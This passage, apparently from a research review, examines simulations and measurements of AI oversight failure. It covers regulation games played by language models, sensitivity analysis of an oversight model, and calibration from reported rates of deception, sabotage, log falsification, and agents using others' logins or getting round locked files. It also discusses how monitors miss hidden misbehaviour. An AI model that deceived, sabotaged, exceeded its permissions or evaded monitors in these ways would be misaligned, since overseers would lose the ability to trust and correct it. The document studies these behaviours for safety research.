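Two much smaller simulations used Concordia, a software library modelled on tabletop role-playing games. Its "game master", usually also a language model, decides what happens when agents act.

The first simulation put twelve agents, including an arbitrator and a security agent, in charge of a digital economy. The agents had cooperative goals, such as ensuring fair access to markets. Within two steps, the simulation produced signs of tampering with audit records and a phishing campaign against engineers. The second simulated a national government. The tax authority and a whistleblower gave conflicting accounts of the same facts, and a leaked recording set off protests that kept investigators from reaching evidence at a port. The experimenter concluded that misaligned behaviour can emerge even when every agent has cooperative goals and no prompt mentions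 corruption.

That conclusion depends on who was responsible for the wrongdoing, since an agent can report tampering without having done any. In the second simulation, agents discovered that the government's message archive had been corrupt since before the crisis began, so nothing they did during the run could have caused it. The language models may have invented the scandal because stories about auditors, fraud investigators and whistleblowers usually contain one. To show misalignment, the experimenter would need a log in which particular agents chose harmful actions.

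These runs are more useful as a source of ideas. In the government simulation, the police moved officers from escorting investigators to controlling crowds, which left gaps in the evidence. None of the rule-based oversight models described earlier includes an emergency that draws overseers away from their work, but a modeller could add one.

### The same regulation game, by theory and by language model

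Comparing a language-model simulation with a solved mathematical model shows more clearly what the language models add. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* used language models to play the game between users, developers and regulators that Alalawi and colleagues had analysed. Each game had one player per role, and either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three. The prompt listed the payoffs for each combination of choices and asked the player to choose.

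When users couldn't see regulators' reputations, the theory usually predicted that users would adopt AI, developers would make it unsafe and regulators would not enforce the rules. GPT-4o mostly departed from these predictions. It tended to refuse the AI when playing a user and often enforced the rules when playing a regulator, especially for a higher reward. Its choices as a developer were inconsistent.

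The results are more revealing for the version in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation.

| Cost of enforcement | Theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust and safe development | Mostly trust and safe development | Mostly distrust and unsafe development |
| 5 | Distrust and unsafe development | Mostly trust and safe development | Mostly distrust and unsafe development |

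In the theory, the cost of enforcement determines the outcome. However, GPT-4o leaned towards trust at both costs, and Mistral Large leaned towards distrust at both. Each model matched the theory at one of the two costs, but this may be only because its answer changed so little.

The two methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. The theory predicts where whole populations end up after players have copied successful strategies for a long time, whereas a single round shows what a language model chooses with no experience of the game. When GPT-4o played ten rounds and could see earlier choices, its results moved closer to the theory's. The developers and regulators it played started out cooperative and became less so. Those played by Mistral Large became less cooperative at first and then recovered.

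Small additions to the prompt also changed the results. In the cheap-enforcement version, where GPT-4o had tended towards trust, the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the user risk-averse or the regulator strict. With most of the personalities, the most common outcome for both language models became distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation. The researchers hypothesise that the training data contains a good deal of public mistrust of AI companies and regulators.

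Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth player, a commentator who can pay to investigate either developers or regulators. In theory, accurate reporting on developers can replace regulation, because users avoid unsafe products and developers have to make safe ones. When language models played the roles, the results largely matched the theory. Developers were mostly safe, regulators never enforced the rules, and commentators investigated when a good reputation was valuable enough. When commentators investigated regulators instead, the theory predicted more enforcement, but the language models playing regulators mostly stayed lax, and those playing developers were unsafe more often than predicted.

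Some of the agreement with theory is easy to achieve. In Balabanova and colleagues' example prompt, enforcement costs 5 and earns the regulator less than not enforcing in all eight situations it could face. A language model can find the theoretical answer by comparing pairs of numbers, without understanding regulation.

The same prompt could confuse the language models. It calls the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that loaded words such as "trust" won't influence the players, and only the payoffs show what each option means. The opening story describes the regulator's lax choice, the developer's risky choice and the user's refusal first, but in the payoffs Option A means enforcement, safe development and adoption for these roles. A model that matched the options to the order of the story would get three of the four roles backwards. The published results don't show whether this happened.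 Swapping the order would show whether it affects the choices.

### Does a believable simulation count as a valid one?

Social scientists disagree about how far to trust these simulations. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg review published simulations of societies and find that validation is weak. Many studies rely on someone's judgement that the agents behave believably. Critics have long complained that agent-based models are hard to test against data, and Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make this worse. They also argue that a simulation does little to explain how a social pattern arises if nobody can see why its agents act as they do.

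Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They accept that results so far are limited and name five problems. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups, tend to please the user, may reach humanlike answers by unhumanlike means, and may fail in situations unlike those already tested. Anthis and colleagues think researchers can make progress on all five, for instance by giving the language model more context or training it on social science data. They think such simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

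The two positions are closer than they first appear, since an exploratory study can suggest a hypothesis without validating it. They also draw on different evidence, as Anthis and colleagues mainly discuss whether a language model responds as human research subjects do, while Larooij and Törnberg are concerned with whole societies of interacting agents. A model that reproduces individual responses well may still reproduce a society badly, because small errors can build up as agents interact. In the oversight model with 2,000 agents, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.03 cut the uncooperative share by more than two-thirds. But when a tenth of an agent's peers are uncooperative, the same change lowers its chance of copying them from 0.5% to 0.3% per step. An experimenter would need thousands of observations to detect that difference in individuals.

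For simulations of oversight, this favours Larooij and Törnberg's caution. Believability is an especially poor test here, because language models were trained on many stories in which AI systems rebel and officials cover things up. A simulation that repeats those stories will look believable whether or not real institutions would fail that way.

### Stand-ins for people, and language models as themselves

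Much of this dispute is about language models that stand in for people. A simulated human regulator is informative only if the language model responds to costs, rewards and public pressure roughly as a human regulator would. GPT-4o and Mistral Large can't both be good stand-ins for the same people, because one was mostly trusting and the other mostly distrustful in the same situation.

Such a resemblance is not necessary when the question is about AI agents themselves. In Emergence World, Claude agents falsely claimed to be poor, which is direct evidence that Claude can make such claims under those conditions. A company that plans to run hundreds of agents could learn more about how they copy one another by testing agents that use the same language model than by assuming a value of β.

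The evidence still depends on the setting. The agents in Emergence World had personalities, feared rivals for scarce credits and could die. The company also used cheaper versions of the language models, which Akkil and colleagues say may behave differently from the strongest ones. A test meant to forecast behavior in a particular workplace would need that workplace's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its language model.

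The regulation game allows both readings, because its researchers also wanted to know how AI systems might behave if organisations used them to help draft rules. If the game is read as a study of that use, the disagreement between GPT-4o and Mistral Large is itself a finding, since an agency's choice of language model could change the advice it gets. But an agency would probably give its AI adviser inspection reports and draft laws, not a table of payoffs and an order to reply with a single option.

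## Assumptions hidden in the rules, and how to expose them

The assumptions in a rule-based simulation can affect its result as much as prompt wording can in a simulation with prompted agents. Six assumptions recur in simulations of oversight: agents never change how they behave, everyone mixes at random, reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, corrections are never applied to cooperative agents, leakage stays constant, and institutions do not react to what they see.

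### Changing one assumption at a time

The oversight model makes all six assumptions. The table shows where its uncooperative share settles when one assumption changes and everything else stays the same. Random mixing has two rows because it applies to both inspection and copying. The new values are invented, like the original ones, so the direction of each change means more than its size.

| Assumption | Changed rule | Agents | Original share | New share |
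|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents never adapt | Uncooperative agents misbehave half as often | 1,000 | 3.1% | 26% |
| Inspection is random | Reviewers are twice as likely to inspect an uncooperative agent | 2,000 | 26% | 3.1% |
| Copying is random | Agents copy only their own team of ten | 2,000 | 26% | 11% |
| Reviewers' errors are independent | All reviewers have the same blind spot | 1,000 | 3.1% | 31% |
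| Reviewers raise no false alarms | Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the cooperative agents they inspect | 1,000 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Leakage is constant | Leakage doubles | 1,000 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Institutions do not react | The company adds ten inspections for each agent caught per step | 2,000 | 26% | 7.8% |

Agents that expect inspections might misbehave less often. With 1,000 agents, halving *p* from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the removal rate *c* from 0.08 to 0.04, exactly as doubling the number of agents did, so the share again settles at 26%. Each uncooperative agent does less harm, but there are so many more of them that total misbehaviour rises from about 15 acts per step to 64. Assuming fixed behaviour therefore tends to make oversight look better than it is. If the threat of inspection led agents to become cooperative, the same assumption would make oversight look worse than it is.

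Assuming that inspections are random tends to make oversight look worse. With 2,000 agents, if reviewers still made 200 inspections but concentrated on agents with suspicious records, each uncooperative agent might face a 20% chance of inspection instead of 10%. That would restore *c* to 0.08 and reduce the share from 26% to 3.1%. But if uncooperative agents learned which signs attract reviewers and cut their chance of inspection to 5%, the share would rise to 61%.

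Random copying overstates the spread when agents work in closed teams, as the earlier calculation for teams of ten showed. It could understate the spread if most agents copy a few others, such as a coordinating agent that assigns everyone's tasks.

The blind spot in the table is a kind of misbehaviour that no reviewer recognises, and a fifth of the agents misbehave this way if they turn uncooperative. Reviewers catch every act of misbehaviour they inspect in the other agents, so the average chance of a catch is still 80%. Nothing ever resets the unrecognised fifth, so all of them eventually turn uncooperative and keep influencing the rest, about 14% of whom are uncooperative at any time.

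Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent can also overstate the value of a second opinion. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of misbehaviour together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same things. With 2,000 agents, a second independent check on every inspected agent would lower the share from 26% to 15%, while a second reviewer with the same weaknesses would change nothing. The assumption is especially doubtful when the reviewers are AI systems running on the same language model.

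Leaving false alarms out of a model makes oversight look more effective than it is, because false alarms take up reviewers' time. In the company with 1,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about ten wrong flags per step alongside 2.5 correct ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Under the table's assumption that clearing up each wrong flag takes as long as five inspections, reviewers would have time for about 162 inspections per step instead of 200.

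A constant leakage rate biases the results in an unknown direction. It overstates the danger if developers learn to avoid accidents, and understates it if newer AI systems are harder to get right. EleutherAI also keeps leakage constant in its average-level model, whereas in *AI 2027* leakage rises sharply and then falls sharply once developers take enough care. EleutherAI thinks leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*.

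A company that reacts to what its reviewers find can do much better than one that doesn't. Under the rule in the table, the company that reacts ends up making about 290 inspections per step. Epidemic models are similarly sensitive to whether people react. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) found that letting people in an average-level model change their behaviour slightly as infections rose delayed the peak by up to 50%.

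An institution can also react in the wrong direction. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents sees only 2.5 catches per step, decides that the problem is small and halves its inspections. Catches immediately drop to about 1.2 per step, which the company could mistake for an improvement, and take about 24 steps to return to their old level. By then the uncooperative share has doubled and is still rising toward 26%.

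### Errors and artefacts

Some rules are in a model because the modeller considers them important to its purpose, and others only because the program can't run without them. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) calls the first kind core assumptions and the second kind accessory assumptions. An artefact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the modeller wrongly believed to be harmless. An error occurs when the program does something other than what its developer believes it does.

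A programmer might mean to draw 200 different agents for inspection but write code that can draw the same agent twice. With 1,000 agents, the reviewers would then inspect only about 181 different agents per step, and the uncooperative share would settle at 3.9% instead of 3.1%. No one could detect this error from the 3.9% figure alone.

The finding that agents make matters worse by holding back could easily be an artefact. In the oversight model, uncooperative agents influence their peers whether or not they misbehave, so halving *p* leaves β unchanged. If agents copy only the misbehaviour they see, halving *p* also halves β. The share of uncooperative agents then settles at 5.7% instead of 26%, and total misbehaviour is about 14 acts per step, slightly below the original 15. Which version is right depends on whether agents become uncooperative by seeing misbehaviour or in some other way,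 such as through shared notes. Galán and colleagues point out that an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it, so the modeller then has to defend it as an ordinary assumption.

### When everyone moves at once

The timing of agents' moves is a common accessory assumption, and it decided the outcome of one well-known simulation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, every player on a square grid played against its neighbours and itself, and then all players simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. The players had no memory, yet cooperators and defectors survived side by side indefinitely. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took the result as evidence that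 territory favours cooperation.

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance reran the game on a grid of 99 by 99 players, with one defector in the centre and cooperators everywhere else. When all players updated together, each responding to the grid as it stood at the end of the last round, the original patterns reappeared and were still there after 217 generations. When players updated one at a time, each responding to the grid as the previous player had just left it, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any starting position with at least one defector.

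Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994), in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, replied that the essential results still hold in continuous time, when players are scattered irregularly, and when winning is partly a matter of chance. Taken together, the exchange probably shows that updating one at a time destroys cooperation only under some settings. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector, EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* reports that a grid promotes cooperation only if players update one at a time.

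In the oversight model, the order of events made little difference. Once the share has settled, at most about two agents in a hundred change state in any step, so updating them at the same time or one by one gives nearly the same result. In the spatial game, by contrast, every player reconsiders in every round.

Whether agents should update simultaneously or one at a time depends on what the model represents. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses simultaneous updating when each generation completely replaces the last, and one-at-a-time updating when generations overlap. Huberman and Glance argue that social systems seldom have a clock that makes everyone act together. A company's AI agents may be an exception, because an update to the language model they share can change all of them at once. Agents that pick up habits from one another's work would still change one by one, so a simulation of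 both processes might need both kinds of updating.

### Describing, rebuilding and checking a model

Grimm and colleagues' ODD format (overview, design concepts and details) for describing simulations helps expose accessory assumptions. An ODD description of the oversight model would state that all changes take effect at the end of a step and that copying depends on the number of uncooperative agents, not on what they do. A reader could then question both choices, but the description alone would not show whether either matters. To find an error, somebody would also have to compare the description with the code.

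A modeller can find out whether a choice matters by changing it. Galán and colleagues recommend building several versions of a model that share its core assumptions but differ in accessory ones, such as the shape of the grid, the way agents learn or the order of turns. Only conclusions that hold in all the versions can be attributed to the core assumptions.

Another programmer can also write the program again from its published description, ideally without seeing the original code. This can reveal errors. If the second programmer correctly drew 200 different agents for inspection, the two programs would give different results, 3.1% and 3.9%, and somebody would have to find out why. It can also reveal artefacts, because the second programmer may choose differently wherever the description leaves something open. The cases that Galán and colleagues list include a model of cooperation by Riolo,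 Cohen and Axelrod, which Edmonds and Hales each rebuilt, one in Java and the other in a very different type of language.

Two programs that draw different random numbers won't match run for run, so they have to be compared over many runs. Agreement shows that the rules produce the result, but it isn't evidence that the rules are right, because both programs contain the same core assumptions.

Testing extreme cases is quicker. In the oversight model, a company that starts with no uncooperative agents should never gain any if there is no leakage, and a company with some leakage and no inspections should end up with only uncooperative agents. A program that fails either test contains an error. Passing both proves little, though, because the faulty program that can draw the same agent twice would also pass.

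Mathematical analysis can reveal more than either of these tests. Galán and Izquierdo analysed Robert Axelrod's 1986 agent-based model of social norms mathematically and found that its long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting conditions, contrary to Axelrod's original conclusion. Stopping a simulation too early can make starting conditions look more important than they are. This could happen in the oversight model, because the larger company approaches its settled share slowly.

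### Varying the numbers, singly and together

Sensitivity analysis shows which of a model's parameters affect its result. In a local analysis, the modeller changes one parameter slightly while keeping the others at their standard values. The table shows how the oversight model's result changes when each parameter in turn is raised by 20%.

| Parameter raised by 20% | Share with 1,000 agents | Share with 2,000 agents |
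|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 26% |
| Leakage, λ | 3.6% | 27% |
| Copying, β | 4.2% | 36% |
| Inspections, *K* | 2.1% | 15% |

In the smaller company, 20% more leakage raises the uncooperative share by almost a fifth, so measuring leakage accurately seems worthwhile. In the larger company, leakage hardly matters, because copying produces most of the uncooperative agents. The result of a local analysis can therefore depend on the parameter values the modeller starts from, and a modeller who doesn't know the true values can't tell which result applies.

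It also misses the effect of changing several parameters together. With 1,000 agents, raising β by 30% increases the share from 3.1% to 5.2%, and lowering the removal rate by 30% increases it to 8.8%. Making both changes increases it to 20%, compared with about 11% if the two effects added up, because together they push copying above the threshold.

In a global analysis, the modeller varies all the uncertain parameters at once across their plausible ranges, as EleutherAI did with seven parameters. Cornell University used both approaches when it had to decide in 2020 whether to reopen its campus. According to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, the modellers varied one of the most influential unknowns while holding the rest fixed. They also ran the simulation with 2,000 combinations of values, spread across the plausible ranges of all the parameters, and estimated how strongly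 each parameter affected the number of infections.

A larger test involved CovidSim, Imperial College London's agent-based model of people and their contacts, which influenced the British government's response to Covid-19 in March 2020. It has 940 parameters. Edeling and Crommelin, who worked on the test, explain that the computation needed rises exponentially with the number of parameters included. Trying every combination of just three values for each of 19 parameters would take more than a billion runs. They and their colleagues first selected 60 parameters, then narrowed these to the 19 that mattered most in exploratory runs. They used about 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, concentrating on the most influential parameters.

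Just three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms began to isolate. Interactions between parameters accounted for only 10% to 20%. The simulation magnified uncertainty, so relative to their averages, predicted deaths varied three times as much as the parameters in the first scenario and twice as much in the second. In the first scenario, average predicted deaths were almost double the single figure from the standard parameter values.

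Even this wide range of predictions did not match the recorded deaths well, and the simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both scenarios. A sensitivity analysis covers only what the modeller varies, so it won't reveal a missing process or a wrong starting date that stays the same in every run. It can also miss a link between parameters. If a modeller drew *p* and β independently for the oversight model, both would be low in some runs, but the results would not indicate that agents who misbehave less might also have less influence.

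Global analysis suits language-model simulations less well, because no range of values covers all the ways in which somebody might have worded the prompt.

### From simulated agents to human agency

A simulation may pass all these checks and still support a much narrower conclusion than its author draws. *Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) presents an agent-based model with four types of agent. Cooperators sustain the group, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit the efforts of others. The simulation exposed them to different levels of crowding, resources and stress, and tracked twelve measures. One measure, called alignment, is how closely the agents' behaviour converges on common goals.

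Agents reached a strong consensus when the population density was below 0.4 and split into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only if resources were at least 6 on the model's scale. Alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions. In an essay about the project, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Monasterio Astobiza concludes that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimisation, and that we have to trade one off against the other.

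That conclusion needs several premises the simulation doesn't supply. One is that real AI systems behave like some mixture of the four types. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) had language models play a cooperation game with their neighbours in a network. About 40% of the GPT-3.5 agents defected, while GPT-4 cooperators heavily outnumbered GPT-4 defectors. Both models are old, but the difference between them suggests that the mixture depends on the AI system and would need measuring for each one.

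The argument is also valid only if "alignment" means the same thing throughout. In the simulation, it means that agents agree with one another, not that they do what their developers intend. A group of AI agents could agree completely on something their developers never wanted, or disagree about how to carry out a task they are all faithfully pursuing.

The essay also claims a trade-off between alignment and diversity, describing agents under high stress that settle into a stable pattern by giving up their individuality. But if alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37, the simulation provides little evidence about what would happen at 0.6 or 0.9, which a forecast about increasingly aligned AI would need.

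The largest gap is that the simulation contains no people. All four types of agent are artificial, so it cannot show human choices becoming fewer. Monasterio Astobiza fills the gap by analogy with hiring software, in which language models filter applicants by fixed criteria and leave less room for human judgement. Studies of hiring software can support that claim about hiring without the simulation. The simulation adds a resemblance between agents that converge and employers who lose discretion, but someone would still have to show that the two have the same cause.

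The paper's abstract is more careful than the essay and warns against treating the patterns as genuine intelligence or sophisticated decision-making. The essay also describes a population of 157,000 agents, while the abstract reports 157,097 iterations. An ODD description would settle which is right, because it would state the number of agents and the number of steps separately.

*Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the harms and benefits of AI are best studied in terms of agency, but that researchers first need better theories of agency and better ways to apply them in agent-based models. To test Monasterio Astobiza's conclusion, a simulation would need at least people who make decisions and a rule for when they hand one over to an AI system. For example, simulated managers might stop making a certain kind of decision themselves once several AI advisers had agreed with one another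 ten times in a row. The modeller could then count the decisions people still make and see whether the number falls faster when the advisers agree more often.

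## Setting the parameters from measurements of real systems

Sensitivity analysis shows which parameters matter, and calibration sets their values so that the model's output matches existing measurements. A modeller can look up some parameters. In the oversight model, for example, a company would know *K*, the number of inspections per step, from its own schedule. The modeller adjusts the others until the model reproduces a measured figure, such as the number of agents that reviewers catch each day.

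The most useful figure for simulations of alignment failure would be how often AI systems misbehave. Published rates range from 0.01% to 94% because the sources measure different behaviours in different situations.

### Deception in everyday use

OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its reasoning models give answers that misrepresent the reasoning or actions behind them, and these are some of the rates closest to ordinary use. The models write out a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. A second AI model, called a monitor, reads this text and flags misleading answers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6% of production traffic, based on large samples from trials before its release. The think tank AEI gives 4.8% for the older o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, drawing on OpenAI's earlier system card (the safety report that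 accompanies a new model) for GPT-5.

GPT-5.1 Thinking, which came out between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, had a rate of 7.7%, so the decline was less steady than those three figures suggest. The rates also may not be fully comparable. In a section added to the GPT-5.2 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's chain of thought is somewhat less informative to a monitor than GPT-5 Thinking's. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from deception that the monitor missed.

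A modeller can correct for a monitor's known errors by multiplying the flagged rate by the share of flags that were right, then dividing by the share of deceptive answers the monitor caught. According to AEI, these shares were 81% and 84%. The correction lowers o3's flagged rate only from 4.8% to 4.6%, because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

The definition of deception is a bigger problem. OpenAI's categories include invented citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and claims to be working in the background. An invented citation in a school essay is a fault, but it has little to do with whether AI systems undermine the people who oversee them. The rate also rises steeply in difficult situations. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about them and required answers in a strict format, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time.

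OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test closer to the relevant kind of work. OpenAI took real coding sessions from inside the company, cut them off partway and had the new model continue them, with a simulator imitating the outside tools. A monitor graded the severity of misbehaviour in the model's final turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases and grade 4 never did, although the monitor found more low-severity misbehaviour. A modeller who counted only grade 3 and above would start from a rate 250 times lower than the 2.5% EleutherAI uses.

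### What an audit score measures

Many other figures come from Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. One AI model, the auditor, creates a scenario and simulates the user and the tools. The model under test responds, and a third model scores the transcript. Anthropic's system cards report its scores for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

An average score doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves. A model that often misbehaves slightly could average 1.5 by scoring 2 on half its transcripts and 1 on the rest. A model that occasionally does something terrible could have the same average by scoring 10 on one transcript in 18 and 1 on the rest. A simulation that tracks the share of uncooperative work would need to distinguish them.

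The auditor also tries to get the model to misbehave. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a guide to judging auditors that accepts undoing a model's reply to try another approach and persisting after a refusal. These are sensible ways to find out whether a model can misbehave, but they reveal little about how often it does so without such pressure. An auditor's results can also depend on its briefing, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found by giving Petri auditors different background material, such as transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark.

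Google DeepMind adapted Petri to measure a rate of misbehaviour closer to the natural one. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces where sabotage would help the model reach some goal. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. According to the company's summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the auditors in these runs were told to set up the scene and watch. When auditors actively tried to provoke misbehaviour, the rate rose to as much as 8%.

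Even the lower figure depends heavily on wording. In one scenario, Gemini summarised a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and sabotaged the task 6.2% of the time. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut this to 0.2%. Lindner and colleagues report that sabotage tends to fall close to zero in more realistic settings with fewer nudges. In separate tests on the company's real safety code, no Gemini model schemed unless the prompt encouraged it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5's deception rate in a test about falsifying logs rose from 3.4% to 21% when the instructions stated its goal more forcefully.

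Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed cases. A modeller shouldn't set the sabotage rate to zero on this basis, because if a model sabotages 1% of tasks, 300 tests would still find no sabotage about one time in twenty.

### One model, three situations, three rates

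Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions. An auditor continued each session towards one of three situations, and a judge recorded whether the tested model overstepped its instructions. A second judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and scenes that Petri had built from scratch less realistic.

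| Situation | What counts as overstepping | Rate across three models |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's login is within reach after the agent's own fails | Using it | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| A file that the task requires the agent to edit is locked | Getting round the lock | 87–94% |

The situation affected the rate far more than the choice of model did. To combine these figures into a single parameter, a modeller would need to know how often each situation arises. For example, if an agent encounters a locked file in 1% of sessions and gets round the lock 90% of the time, locked files add 0.9 percentage points to the share of sessions with misbehaviour. If it encounters one in 10% of sessions, they add 9 percentage points.

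In some of the login tests, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the chance that it would use one it had found is higher than 1–6%. The judge in the question-only tests was instructed to count edits to comments and documentation. A human who checked the results did not count these edits, and by that standard only about 55% of the judge's positive findings were correct.

Rules also made a large difference. When Lim and Neo added an explicit instruction not to edit or unlock read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the lock entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. A rate measured in a company with clear written rules might be badly wrong for one without them.

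### Incident reports and what they leave out

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases from outside the laboratory, often from press reports. This avoids the problem of artificial test settings, but researchers usually can't calculate a failure rate from the databases because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The number of entries also depends on how often people notice and report incidents. If AI agents cause 100 incidents one year and people report 10% of them, the database gains 10 entries. If they cause 50 the next year and people report 40%, it gains 20, so incidents appear to have doubled although they halved. The databases also miss misbehaviour that nobody notices, which is the kind that matters most to a model of failing oversight.

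Incident databases are better evidence that a failure mechanism can occur than of how often it does. Companies' own records could support a rate, because they also include uneventful tasks. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company analysed a million coding-agent tasks. The company said that most of the incidents it flagged involved agents misunderstanding instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively, rather than deliberately acting against the company. But even a rate from these records would cover only flagged incidents.

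### From 2.5% observed to 5% actual

EleutherAI used OpenAI's deception rates and Gram to put observed misbehaviour at 1–5%, and chose 2.5% as its central value. Gram's rate may be too high because its scenarios contain incentives to misbehave. But the figures may be too low because AI systems reportedly cheat more on difficult problems, which are probably more common in AI development than in everyday ChatGPT use. EleutherAI considered correcting for each effect, but could not tell which was larger and made neither correction.

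The observed rate of 2.5% is the true uncooperative share multiplied by observability, so calculating the share requires an estimate of observability. EleutherAI has no direct measurement of it. In experiments where AI agents hid a side task, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of them, depending partly on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. EleutherAI also considered cybersecurity, where the rate at which organisations detect breaches themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade. That figure probably overstates observability, since breaches that nobody discovers can't be counted. From this evidence, EleutherAI uses a range of 30–90% for observability and a central value of 50%, which gives a true share of 5%.

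To estimate leakage, EleutherAI then assumes that leakage adds as much to today's uncooperative share as fixes and dilution remove, and solves for the leakage rate. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the observability range and gives the long-run solution of EleutherAI's equations for each. As in the central case, each row assumes that observability would stay at its present level if uncooperative labour remained rare.

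| Observability today | True share today | Implied leakage | Settled uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | About 5% | About 6% |
| 50% | 5% | About 6% | 25% |
| 30% | 8.3% | About 9% | 100% |

All three rows match an observed rate of 2.5%, yet one ends safely below EleutherAI's 10% threshold and another ends with no cooperative labour. Measuring the observed rate more precisely would not help to choose among them.

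The assumption that observability is already stable is also weak. EleutherAI's only reason for it is that AI development has gone on long enough for monitoring and evasion to balance. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, and concludes that current oversight relies on features of AI systems that are likely to erode, such as today's models reasoning in text that people can read. The institute adds that some of this erosion could go unnoticed.

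### The four-month half-life

EleutherAI uses Petri scores from five Anthropic system cards to estimate how quickly developers fix known misbehaviour. Each card reports scores for several generations of models on the same version of the Petri audit, so a falling score suggests that newer models misbehave less in the ways the audit covers. The lowest possible score is 1, so EleutherAI subtracts 1 before measuring the decline. For example, if a score falls from 1.8 to 1.4 in four months, the part above the minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which gives a half-life of four months. Without the subtraction, the half-life would appear to be about 11 months.

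The half-life across the five cards is about four months, and EleutherAI bases its fix rate of 1.27 on this figure. The individual cards give fix rates from about 1.1 to 2.0, but the doubling time of AI labour adds more uncertainty. EleutherAI puts it at three to seven months, taking the upper end from the growth of AI companies' revenue and the lower end from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Even if the half-life were exactly four months, the fix rate could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.75, and at 0.75 the central case fails completely.

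A score may also fall because developers removed the behaviour, because they made it milder without making it rarer, or because newer models recognise the audit more often and behave better during it. Only removal counts as a fix in EleutherAI's equations.

### Values that rest on judgement

For several other parameters, EleutherAI had little or no data.

| Parameter | Central value | Reason for the choice |
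|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI work compared with human work | Equal | No evidence that either is more careful |
| Self-propagation of uncooperative labour compared with cooperative labour | Equal | General arguments |
| Evasion per unit of uncooperative labour, compared with monitoring per unit of cooperative labour | Twice as much | Evaders probably have more to lose from a single failure |
| AI systems' skill at monitoring compared with people's | Equal | A starting assumption |
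| Share of caught work that is destroyed | 70% | A rough weighting of filters against retraining |
| Speed-up that AI now gives to human developers | 20% | Higher self-reported gains, reduced by a guess |

EleutherAI says that better evidence could easily overturn many of its parameter values. Some of these guesses strongly affect the result. For example, it has no strong reason to think that the evasion ratio is 2 rather than 10. With a ratio of 10 and everything else unchanged, the uncooperative share in the central case goes to 100% instead of settling at 25%. Other guesses, such as the destroyed share, are less worrying because they hardly affect the result.

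### Measuring the catch rate directly

Since so much depends on observability, it would help to measure it separately from the misbehaviour rate, for example by planting known cases and counting how many the auditors find. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the company's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage it and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two. This is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 40% of saboteurs would still find three out of three about 6% of the time. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal their behaviour, so the test does not measure how often the audit would catch models that hide what they are doing.

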